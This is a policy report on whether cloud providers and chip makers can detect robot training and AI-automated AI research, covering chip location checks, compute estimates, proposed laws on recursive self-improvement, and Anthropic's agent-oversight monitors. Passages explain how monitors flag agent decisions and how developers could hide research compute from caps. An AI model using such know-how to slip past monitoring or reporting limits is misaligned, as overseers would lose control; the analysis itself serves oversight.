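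Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues wrote in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) that it was not possible to know where a chip was, or who owned it, after export. When used Jetson computers, which NVIDIA sells for robots, appeared on second-hand markets, the company said it "cannot track products after they are sold", according to HotHardware's *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips*.

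NVIDIA can now monitor some of its data-centre chips while they are in use, if their owners agree. It announced software for monitoring large numbers of chips in December 2025 and has since released a service called Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a small program on each machine, which sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud, including power, temperature, utilisation and errors. Customers can also view their chips by location. On newer chips, the service checks daily that nobody has tampered with the hardware's built-in software.

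Rahman and Tajdari used several of these readings to recognise training, so NVIDIA could probably learn to do so too, at least for customers who sign up. NVIDIA presents the service as a way to find faults and idle chips, and it has published the program's code so that customers can check what it sends. A customer with something to hide can choose not to install it. The service does not cover Jetson, so it provides no information about the computer inside a robot. NVIDIA also operates hundreds of thousands of chips in its own cloud, DGX Cloud, where it is in the same position as any other cloud provider.

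### How a location check works

Governments have shown more interest in where chips are than in what they compute, mainly because they want to stop smuggling. The usual proposal is to estimate a chip's location from the time a signal takes to travel. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a network of trusted computers, called landmark servers, near the main data-centre hubs. A server sends the chip a short message and measures how long the reply takes. The chip signs its reply with a unique secret key, so another computer cannot answer in its place.

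Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server sends a chip a message and receives a reply 3 milliseconds later, the signal has covered at most 600 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. If the owner claims the chip is in Singapore and a server there receives such a reply, the chip cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from Shanghai would take at least 38 milliseconds.

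The owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster, so a fast reply can prove that a chip is near a server. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away, since the network may just be busy. Replies to several servers narrow down the location. The check works only if the key stays inside the chip, because anyone who extracted it could answer from somewhere else.

Similar systems may already be in use. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that Alphabet tracks its own AI chips across all its data centres. TechInformed, also citing Reuters, describes an NVIDIA location feature that customers would install themselves. It measures how long a chip takes to communicate with NVIDIA's servers.

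The chip industry has publicly questioned whether it could do this for every exported chip. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that can help detect smuggling. Signal-based checks are only one option, and the Commerce Department could choose regular inspections instead (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom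 America, 2026). Foster's account is plausible, since NVIDIA has built a voluntary version.

With a working location check, a chip maker would know which country a chip was in, but not what work it was doing. The check might not apply to robots. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an early draft of the bill excluded consumer hardware and "edge devices", meaning computers that process data where it arises rather than in a data centre. The computer inside a robot would normally be an edge device.

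## Would training and running robots show up in compute records?

Under a rule based on the size of a training run, a cloud company would almost never have to report a robot developer, because robot models have been too small. At 40 percent utilisation, the roughly 50,000 H100 chip-hours of GR00T N1's main training run come to:

50,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP

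That is about 1/1,400 of the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP threshold in the 2023 US executive order. Even at 100 percent utilisation, the run would have used less than 1/500 of the threshold.

### How robot models compare with other AI

GR00T N1's training compute is typical of models for robotic manipulation. Epoch AI's *Compute for robotic manipulation* estimates the training compute of 26 models that developers had tested on real robots handling objects. As of mid-2025, the largest used about 1 percent as much compute as the leading models in other fields.

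Epoch's estimates include the training of any earlier model whose parameters affect what the robot does. Most robot developers start from a vision-language model that someone else trained on images and text, so their own training is only part of the total. Epoch could separate out the robot training for ten models. The largest amount was about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, for GR00T N1.5.

A later version, GR00T N1.7, took about as much computing to train. NVIDIA's model card bases its estimate of the electricity used on 256 GB200 chips running for 120 hours, or about 30,700 chip-hours. A GB200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so at 40 percent utilisation the total is again about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

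| Model | Developer | Training FLOP | Times below 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 and π0.5 | Physical Intelligence | 6.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> each | 1,600 |
| Helix | Figure | 8.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 1,100 |
| GR00T N1 | NVIDIA | 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 700 |
| GR00T N1.5 | NVIDIA | 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 170 |
| GR00T N1.7 (without earlier models) | NVIDIA | about 10<sup>23</sup> | 1,000 |

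Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics is missing because Epoch could not estimate its compute even to within a factor of 30. It may be the most awkward case for a reporting rule because Google built it on Gemini. Epoch estimates that training the largest version of the first Gemini took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the rule counts the compute used to train the earlier model, a robot model built on a frontier model could cross the reporting threshold with hardly any robot training; otherwise, it would fall far below.

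Epoch AI attributes the gap mainly to a shortage of robot data, since some companies that build robot models also train far larger models of other kinds. The companies training those larger models already have the chips, so robot training could grow quickly if the data shortage eased. Experiments at the electronics company Xiaomi support the view that data is the main limit. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) compared models of 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters trained on the same 20,000 hours of recordings. The larger models predicted movements better, but adding data helped more.

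### A rule of thumb that fits robots badly

An outsider who has no access to the bill can often estimate a training run from the model and its data:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a small piece of input, such as part of a word or a patch of an image. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two for the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and four for the rest. Training a text model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, roughly as much as training GR00T N1.

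The rule works when every token passes through every parameter and training adjusts all of them. Robot developers often freeze part of the model, using it without changing it. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) therefore counts two operations for each frozen parameter and six for each one in training, or eight if the program repeats some calculations to save memory.

Freezing part of a model can make the rule overestimate computing by a large factor. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) attached a small trainable part, which produces the movements, to a frozen DeepSeek model with 552 billion parameters. They ran the frozen model over the training data once, stored the results and reused them. If training went through the data ten times, the rule would give 60 operations per frozen parameter and token, although the chips had performed at most two. The overestimate is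 even larger because the DeepSeek model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

The rule can also underestimate the computing used. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) describes a robot model whose vision part has few parameters but needs a lot of computing, because it processes many image patches from three cameras. Xiaomi sends each training example through the movement part of its model four times, with different random noise added each time. Counting each example once would miss three-quarters of that part's computing.

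Robot developers also tend to publish their data in hours, which are hard to convert into tokens. GR00T N1 turns each camera image into 64 tokens, so an hour at 20 images per second comes to 4.6 million tokens. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) reports 1.5 million tokens for about 13 seconds of driving data from seven cameras and a laser scanner.

The rule proves unreliable when applied backwards to GR00T N1. For a model with 2.2 billion parameters, 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would mean training on 5.5 trillion tokens, equal to 1.2 million hours of video from one camera, but NVIDIA had thousands of hours. Training may have repeated the data many times, the chips may have run at well below 40 percent utilization, or each image may have needed more computation than its token count suggests.

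Researchers who need an accurate figure count the operations directly. *RoboJEPA* (2026) adds up every operation in one training step and multiplies by the number of steps. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) uses operations per image instead of the rule based on parameter count, because its models apply the same parameters many times across each image. Both methods require the developer's program, which a cloud provider normally cannot look at, so the provider is better off estimating from chip-hours.

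### Are robot models catching up?

World models come much closer to the reporting line. A world model predicts how a scene will change, usually by generating video, and robot developers use it to produce training data or as the starting point for a robot model. NVIDIA trained the larger version of *Cosmos 3* (2026) on 17.86 trillion tokens of images, video and sound. Its published speeds, 7.57 million tokens per chip-hour and 6.73 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second on each chip, are enough to estimate the total:

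17.86 trillion ÷ 7.57 million ≈ 2.4 million chip-hours

2.4 million × 3,600 × 6.73 × 10<sup>14</sup> ≈ 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

A shorter second stage adds about a tenth more compute. This brings the whole run to about one-sixteenth of the threshold, not counting the compute used to train the vision-language model that NVIDIA started from.

But the Cosmos 3 training run would have been hard to recognise as robotics. The first stage used general images and video. NVIDIA didn't add data that pairs video with movements until the second stage, where it made up a quarter of the mix. It then turned versions of Cosmos 3 into an image generator, a video generator and a robot controller. Robot developers can build on a model like this without repeating the large run, so a reporting threshold based on the size of a training run might cover the company that trained the general model but none of the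 companies that put it into robots.

Computing for synthetic data closes less of the gap. An L40 performs at most about 1.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40 percent utilisation, the 105,000 L40 hours that NVIDIA used to generate video for GR00T N1 add about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, bringing the total to 10<sup>23</sup>. Preparing real data also takes computing. Xiaomi used a 27-billion-parameter language model to describe more than 100,000 hours of recordings, which took about two weeks. A provider would probably classify that work as inference.

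Repeated training runs can use far more computing than a single run. *LAP* (2026), a paper on a robot model with three billion parameters, reports about 50 hours on 64 of Google's AI chips for each final training run. The researchers carried out about 200 large runs, including those for comparison models, which took more than 4,000 hours on the same number of chips. That total excludes early tests, debugging and the later adaptation of the models to particular tasks. The provider's bill would be at least 80 times the bill for one final run, and a reporting threshold based on single runs would leave out nearly all of that computing.

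Robot models may still reach the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP line within a few years. Training compute for the leading models, including the earlier models they build on, grew about 4.5-fold a year from 2018 to August 2025, according to Epoch. If that continued, it would reach the line in early 2028. Figure could reach it by itself under its $3.5 billion contract with Nscale. Assuming an H100 costs $3 an hour, the contract would buy 1.2 billion chip-hours, or about 1.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. A model that used a tenth of that would be over the line, though Figure will presumably spend much of the money on simulation, experiments and smaller models.

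Robot training can be too small for anyone to notice. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, mentions a method that trains a robot model in eight hours on one consumer graphics card. The experiments in *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) took about 1,500 chip-hours on a shared university cluster, so no commercial cloud company has a record of them.

A cloud company sometimes has better records than the developer. robocurve's *GR00T N1.7* is the model card for a version adapted to a two-armed robot. It names Modal as the cloud company but lists the number of chips, training time, total compute and cost as unknown. The team reconstructed the card from leftover files. Modal's billing system should still have most of those figures, although it may not show that the customer was training a robot.

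Some developers may not need to train a robot model. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller without robot-specific training and reports competitive results on established tests. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) notes that robotics companies mostly scale up their own models on their own data, but argues that general models could overtake them. The training run would then be large enough to report, but it would appear as the training of a general AI model.

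### Running a robot is harder to see

A trained robot model can often run without a data centre. The Jetson Thor computer in NVIDIA's humanoid design has 128 gigabytes of memory, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA builds open Isaac GR00T humanoid reference design for robotics research*. The GR00T N1.7 model has three billion parameters, which would take up about 6 gigabytes of that memory at 16-bit precision.

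GR00T N1 generates a batch of 16 movements in 64 milliseconds on an Nvidia L40 GPU. If the robot had to reach that GPU over the internet, a slow or broken connection would leave it waiting for the next batch.

Larger models may move some of this work back to servers. ScaleVLA needs four H200 data-centre chips, and the full DeepSeek model takes up 276 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter, which is too much for Jetson Thor. Better performance gives developers a good reason to accept the extra hardware. When Yu and colleagues tested a real two-armed robot, ScaleVLA plugged in a charger in nine out of ten attempts, compared with four out of ten for a version built on a model with two billion parameters. Each batch of movements took 384 milliseconds to arrive, which was fast enough for the task.

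If a company ran 1,000 robots this way and gave each one four chips of its own, it would need 4,000 H200s. Robots could share chips, since each needs a new batch only now and then, but the fleet would still produce a substantial bill. However, the servers might be in the factory. NVIDIA's robot controller based on Cosmos 3 runs on two workstation chips, which any company can buy and install on site. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) is about running such models for whole factories.

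General-purpose models leave the most detailed records. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, Galbot (2026) used Astra to control simulated robots directly. Fifty attempts at a set of tasks used 1.13 billion tokens, or about 23 million per attempt. Thirty seconds of walking took 250 requests. Each request took about 40 seconds, which adds up to almost three hours, so the researchers had to pause the simulation while Astra worked.

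OpenAI receives the instructions and camera images in such requests, so it could tell that a customer was steering a robot. A cloud company that hosts OpenAI's models would see only that OpenAI was running more inference. For this kind of robot, the model's developer would be a much better source than the compute provider.

### What chip and software makers know

Jetson sales are a more useful guide to where robots are being built than any training record, because they include buyers that never rent a data centre. But they would miss robots that use ordinary chips. The LAP researchers ran their robot on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. The survey of robot models describes SmolVLA, which can run on a consumer graphics card or even on an ordinary processor with no AI chip. NVIDIA sells huge numbers of gaming cards and has no reason to ask buyers which ones they will use to control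 robots.

The maker of simulation software has a clearer idea of what the computing is for. NVIDIA designed Isaac Sim for robotics, and hardly anyone would use it to build a chatbot. *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (2026) describes how GR00T's developers use it to generate data and test tasks such as pouring nuts and sorting exhaust pipes. NVIDIA has a customer record for users who run the software as a hosted service or pay for support, but it may have little more than a record of the download for those who just run it on their own machines.

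A developer could also use software from another source. Even NVIDIA built the simulated tasks for GR00T N1 in RoboCasa, an open framework from academic researchers. Reports from one software maker would therefore be incomplete, and a developer could easily avoid appearing in them.

NVIDIA is unusual because it sells data-centre chips, robot computers and simulation software, and also runs a cloud. If it combined its records from these businesses, it might identify many robot developers that no single set of records would reveal. However, it would also be gathering information about companies that compete with its partners, and many customers would object.

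### Signs of robotics work, and what else looks like them

A cloud provider might still try to recognise robotics workloads from outside, using the network traffic and power readings that can distinguish training from inference. It could look for simulation software, sensor uploads, or steady connections to a fleet of machines.

Unless a customer selects a robot simulator from the provider's own catalogue, the provider may only see that the customer uses graphics chips to render scenes and other chips to train a model. Game and film studios also render scenes and increasingly train models. Computing for games can closely resemble computing for robotics. For example, NVIDIA used the GR00T architecture and tens of thousands of hours of interaction in virtual environments to build NitroGen, a model that plays video games. Even if a provider could somehow recognise a GR00T model from its power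 use, it would confuse NitroGen with a robot model.

Robots upload more than video. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists depth cameras, laser scanners, joint positions, and sensors for force and touch. Cars with driver assistance also have cameras and laser scanners but do not handle objects, so touch data would be a much better sign of a robot. However, the provider would have to open the customer's files to find it.

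Many developers also rely less and less on robots for their data. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours of data came from people who carried handheld grippers with cameras through homes, shops and factories. *HumanScale* (2026) finds that first-person video of people can be better than robot recordings for the first stage of training. In a cloud provider's records, a developer who uploads such video looks much like a video site.

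A fleet that runs from the cloud would have a more distinctive traffic pattern. Each robot sends images and receives short lists of numbers many times a minute throughout its shift. Cloud gaming sends button presses up and video down, so a provider could probably rule it out. Security cameras are harder to exclude because they also send images all day and receive very little. Robots that carry their own model may upload everything once a night, which would look like an office backing up its files.

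Several signs together would be stronger evidence than any one alone. A customer that runs simulations, receives video from hundreds of fixed addresses and regularly sends new models back to them may well operate robots, but a car company improving its driver assistance would show the same signs. To settle whether the car company is a correct match, a reporting rule would have to specify whether a car that partly drives itself counts as a robot. No published test appears to measure how accurately a provider could identify robotics work from such signs.

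### Why most alarms would be false

Even a fairly accurate test would flag mostly the wrong customers, because robot developers are rare. Take an invented cloud company with 10,000 customers, of which 100 develop robots. Its test detects 90 percent of the robot developers and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else:

100 × 0.90 = 90 robot developers correctly flagged

9,900 × 0.05 = 495 other customers wrongly flagged

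Only 90 of the 585 flagged customers, or 15 percent, develop robots, and the test misses another ten robot developers. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are 99 other customers for every robot developer. The test would need a much lower false-alarm rate to be useful.

| Other customers wrongly flagged | False alarms | Flagged customers that develop robots |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 495 | 15 percent |
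| 3 percent | 297 | 23 percent |
| 1 percent | 99 | 48 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 10 | 90 percent |

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier only had to detect whether a chip was training a model, and its false-alarm rate was about 3 percent. Identifying what the model is for is harder, so a false-alarm rate of 5 percent may be optimistic.

The same test would work much better at a cloud company that specialises in robotics, though such a company already knows what its customers do. If 50 of its 100 customers developed robots, the test would flag 45 of them and wrongly flag two or three others.

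A general cloud provider could check each flagged customer by hand, starting with its website. This would clear most of the 495 and confirm most of the 90, since robot companies usually advertise their robots. But the provider could have found those companies without the test by searching for their names. The test would be worth running only if it found developers that hide what they do, and they are the most likely to disguise their work or move it to their own machines.

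## Would AI that improves AI show up in compute records?

The companies most likely to automate AI research are already among the largest users of AI chips, so no classifier is needed to find them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research, training and inference used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The total for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta was probably under half. A provider's records would show that such a developer could do a great deal of AI research, but they contain very little to indicate whether people or AI systems are doing it.

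### What automated research runs on

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean only an AI system developing its own successor with full autonomy, and says Anthropic has not reached that point. For now, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) do part of the work under human direction.

An agent usually tests a change by training a small model. If the change helps, the developer tries it on larger models, and the best changes go into the full training run for the next product.

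The agent's thinking and programming are inference, the same kind of work the chips do when a model helps a paying customer with a program. The experiments are mostly training, although reinforcement learning also involves a lot of inference. Tests of the finished model are inference too.

The agents may account for only a small part of the bill. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents for 30 days. Each reads and writes 10 million tokens a day, using a model that applies 100 billion parameters to every token, at two operations per parameter:

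10,000 × 10 million × 30 × 2 × 100 billion = 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

Even at 10 percent utilisation, about 2,300 H100s could do this in a month. If the agents then start 1,000 experiments of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP each, about the size of the training run for GR00T N1.7, the experiments would total 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and keep nearly 100,000 H100s busy for the month at 40 percent utilisation. Having people design the same experiments instead would reduce total H100 time by only about 2 percent. A company with bigger models or more agents would use more compute to run them, but its experiments would probably grow as well.

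Together, the experiments reach the reporting line in the 2023 executive order, but a rule based on single training runs would miss them all.

Automation might still leave indirect traces. A provider could notice that a customer was starting ten times as many small training runs as before, or that runs started as often at four in the morning as at noon. But both patterns could have other causes, since a company that hires more people also runs more experiments, and researchers have long queued jobs to run overnight.

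### The same invoice for different work

Consider three invented developers that each rent 100,000 identical chips for a month.

| Chips used for | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 80,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Training the next model | 10,000 | 70,000 | 20,000 |
| Experiments | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Research agents | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

Suppose three companies receive identical invoices for computing. Company A has a popular product, company B is in the middle of a big training run, and company C has handed much of its research to AI. Telling them apart would require knowing how each company divides its chips among different uses, which is an internal decision.

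Technical data could narrow this down. A classifier that can separate training from inference would pick out A, which does mostly inference. Traffic inside the data centre would help to distinguish B, whose 70,000 chips constantly exchange results, from C, whose experiments run on many small groups of chips. C's agents are harder to identify. Unlike a chatbot, they mostly read and write the company's own files, so a provider might notice 10,000 chips doing inference without serving outside users. But a developer generating training data or testing a model before release would produce the same pattern.

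Safety research is even harder to distinguish from other research. An experiment meant to make a model more honest and one meant to make it a better programmer may use the same code on the same chips, with different data. A provider might notice if a developer moved many chips from automated research to serving customers. If the developer moved them to safety work instead, which is the other option IFP suggests, almost nothing the provider can measure would change.

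### How much of the research AI does

Developers have far better information, and Anthropic has published some of it. In September 2026, the company estimated that its AI model Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute.

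*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured how much AI contributes to its internal work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into a tree of 542 kinds of work, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then examined how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude rated each kind on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works entirely alone. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise.

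No kind of work reached AL5. In more than 90 percent of the work, AI at least collaborated with people. That helps explain how the share led by Claude could rise so steeply in six months. If Claude was already close to leading many of the tasks it collaborated on, a modest improvement in the model would let it lead a lot of them at once.

The most obvious weakness is that Claude graded its own contribution, which it might overestimate or underestimate. A separate copy of Claude could easily make the same mistakes, but people could regrade a random sample to check. The choice of documents may also matter, because agents leave a written record of nearly everything they do, while researchers sometimes solve problems in conversations that nobody records. Still, to account for the rise from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, the error would have to have grown a great deal over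 those months.

The estimate also does not measure speed. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic judged in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. This is compatible with the 26 percent, because when AI finishes the programming sooner, people may then wait for chips to become free.

Tests of particular research skills support the same conclusion. IFP distinguishes software engineering from "research taste", the ability to choose experiments worth running. Taste is harder to test, but Anthropic tried by comparing Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's choice held up 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. In a longer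 test on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models recovered 97 percent of the performance at stake, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time recovered 23 percent. Anthropic ran both tests on its own models, and the second used a problem on which progress is easy to score.

Forecasts differ. IFP cites leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic who say they expect full automation by 2028, and a simple model from the research organisation METR in which AI does over 99 percent of the tasks by 2032.

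Anthropic's most relevant measure for compute reporting is its breakdown of compute between AI development and safety research. The breakdown covers a single week, 13 to 20 July. The start or end of one large training run can change the result for such a short period, so a company that could choose its own week could pick a flattering one. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, and that safety's share of compute is therefore a poor guide to the effort behind it.

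Anthropic's oversight figures indicate how much detail a developer holds. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August, and an automatic monitor had blocked about 0.002 percent of them. Another system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of the most urgent reach a person. These logs are the best evidence of what AI does in research at Anthropic, but a cloud company that rents chips to Anthropic would not normally have them.

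### Proposals to make developers report

Four proposals from 2026 explicitly address self-improving AI, and all of them would require AI developers to do the reporting. None would require cloud companies or chip makers to report how their customers use AI to build AI.

The most detailed is California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December with the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a sponsor. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain its provisions in *Analyzing SB 27*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They support the bill and advised one of the organisations behind it, but they are also frank about its faults.

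SB 27 would apply to a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year and has trained at least one model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Becker expects this to cover the five fastest-moving companies, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). From April 2027, the bill would cap the percentage of its compute that such a developer could use for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill does not yet give the percentage.

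It would also impose a waiting period before a developer could use a new model to automate research on the next one, though the developer could sell the new model immediately. The length of the waiting period is also undecided, and California's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. A cloud provider could do little to help enforce the waiting period, because old and new versions of a model with the same design perform the same calculations with different parameters and would look almost identical from outside.

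Under the bill, each developer would publish a monthly report on its models' capabilities, staff surveys about how much AI speeds up their work, and its compute. The compute figures would be split between risk reduction, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, which summarises Becker's press release. An invoice does not break compute down by these uses.

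White writes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that independent evaluators would verify the companies' reports. Lifland and colleagues add that verification becomes compulsory only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect, and that the regulator could not audit the companies itself before then. One member of the group gives a 50% chance that AI will outperform the best human AI researchers by May 2027, a month after the cap begins. If that happens, the most important reports would be filed before verification is compulsory.

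Another problem is how to count. SB 27 measures compute in operations but lets each developer choose the method. Take a company with 40,000 chips on research and 60,000 identical chips serving customers. Research chips run at 40 percent utilisation and the others at 20 percent, because they spend more time waiting for data from memory. If the company counts the operations its chips could have performed, research takes 40 percent of the total. If it counts the operations they did perform, the share is:

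(40,000 × 0.4) ÷ (40,000 × 0.4 + 60,000 × 0.2) = 57 percent

With a cap of 50 percent, the company would break the law under one method but be able to use more chips under the other. A company with several types of chip has even more freedom to choose. The state could remove much of this freedom by prescribing a single formula.

Developers could also do research with models trained on less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which the waiting period exempts. 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation can do about that much computation in a month. Lifland and colleagues think training methods improve so fast that a new model below that threshold could already outperform the larger, older models that a waiting period of several months would allow. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. They also worry that a startup could do the research with a large developer's model and pass on the results.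 The developer's records would show the startup as an ordinary customer.

Some supporters of safety legislation have doubts about the cap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses SB 27 but writes that a year earlier he would have feared a clumsy or overly aggressive implementation. He also mentions that Roon, an OpenAI employee, likes other parts of the bill but is uneasy about limiting research to a fraction of compute. Under such a cap, a developer that doubled its chips for customers could also double its research and still comply. The Office of Emergency Services would gain other powers, including the power to limit the rate of progress, partly for cases that a percentage cannot handle.

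Lawmakers introduced SB 27 alongside other bills. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. AB 1, which Mowshowitz also reviews, would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and place outside evaluators inside companies.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, prefers that developers report confidentially to the federal government. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), published in August, proposes that developers report every quarter on the automation of their research and on how well people oversee it, and that they report any major change within four business days. In October, ARI followed up with a framework on how companies use AI to develop new models, which DiMolfetta (2026) covers in *Policy proposal would require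 firms to disclose how they use AI*.

Confidentiality lets a company disclose more to an official than to its competitors, but it also prevents outside researchers from looking for mistakes. ARI therefore wants the reports to centre on metrics that someone can audit. Chip-hours by project would be fairly easy to audit. "Share of research led by AI" would be harder, unless the auditor could see the same work records as the company.

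In its June blueprint for a federal law, OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models, measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. Developers would also have to assess their own progress, publish how they track it, and hire an independent auditor once a year.

Khan (2026) reviews the blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan mainly objects that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, and that OpenAI would have CAISI develop one later with the companies being measured. Companies could also black out trade secrets in their public reports. The annual audit would not catch a misleading omission, since it only tests whether a company follows its own safety framework. Khan suggests that companies also file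 a complete version with a regulator, who could compare it with the public one.

Under the blueprint, federal law would also displace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that this could happen years before CAISI's methods are ready. SB 27, which did not exist in June, is exactly the kind of law that could be displaced in the meantime. Anthropic's September measurements weaken Khan's objection somewhat, because they give CAISI a method to start from and criticise, though the industry has not agreed on it.

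Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, announced the most drastic of the four proposals in September. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes his planned Human Control Over AI Act, based on a summary he gave to the broadcaster CNBC. The act would ban AI models that recursively improve themselves until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would license the training and release of frontier models, and independent auditors inside each company would report directly to it. The agency would also regulate the advanced chips the companies use, which is the closest any of the four proposals comes to involving chip makers.

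A ban does not require a compute total, but it must define which work is forbidden. If "recursively self-improve" means that AI builds its successor alone, Anthropic's own figures suggest that nobody there has broken the ban. If it means that AI does a substantial part of the work, Anthropic may be breaking the ban every day. Auditors inside the company could judge such cases far better than a cloud provider, but they would first need to know which meaning applied.

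### What a provider could add

A compute provider could confirm a developer's total computing use but seldom its purpose, which is what all four proposals are about. The total is still useful because the share used for a given purpose is calculated from it, and having an independent total makes some false reports much harder.

Suppose the law caps research at 30 percent of compute. A developer uses 50,000 chips for research and 70,000 for customers, so research takes 42 percent. It could appear to meet the cap by leaving 20,000 research chips out of its report, which would then show 30,000 for research and 70,000 for customers, exactly 30 percent. Anyone who compared the report with the provider's invoice for 120,000 chips would see the discrepancy without looking at the developer's code.

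The developer could instead declare all 120,000 chips but move 14,000 from the research column to the customer column. That gives 36,000 for research and 84,000 for customers, so the research share is again 30 percent, and the invoice matches. The provider could uncover this only with more intrusive data, such as network traffic showing that many of the supposed customer chips exchanged hardly any data with the outside world. An auditor could also compare the declared customer chips with the developer's sales. The developer would then have to keep its invoices, network traffic and accounts consistent with the false figures, and the staff who prepared those figures would know they were false.

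The comparison works only if a regulator asks every large provider for the same customer's total, because a developer that rents from three cloud companies could leave one out of its report. It works less well for Google, which trains its models in its own data centres and would in effect be confirming its own report. The closest independent records for Google come from the firms that make its chips and supply its electricity, and these measure its computing capacity rather than its use.

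Provider records would be particularly useful in California between April 2027 and October 2028, when nobody would have to verify the monthly reports. Cloud companies already keep invoices, so the state could compare their totals with the reported ones from the first month, long before evaluators had learned to judge what counts as research. SB 27 would need a clause that lets the regulator request the invoices.

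## What have governments asked compute providers to report so far?

Governments have mostly asked compute providers who their customers are and where their chips go, and much less often what the customers compute. The United States, which has gone furthest, came close to a general system of compute reporting in 2024 but abandoned it. It returned to the subject in November 2026 with a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. None of these measures appears to single out robots or automated AI research.

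### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from AI developers and from owners of large computing clusters, and to draft a rule for cloud companies.

Developers had to tell the government about any training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and report how they protected the finished model and how it performed in safety tests. Anyone who bought, built or owned a cluster capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second had to report its location and total computing power. That threshold equals about 100,000 H100s in one data centre at 16-bit precision. Owners, including cloud companies, did not have to name the customers who used the cluster or say whether its chips trained robots, ran a chatbot or stood idle.

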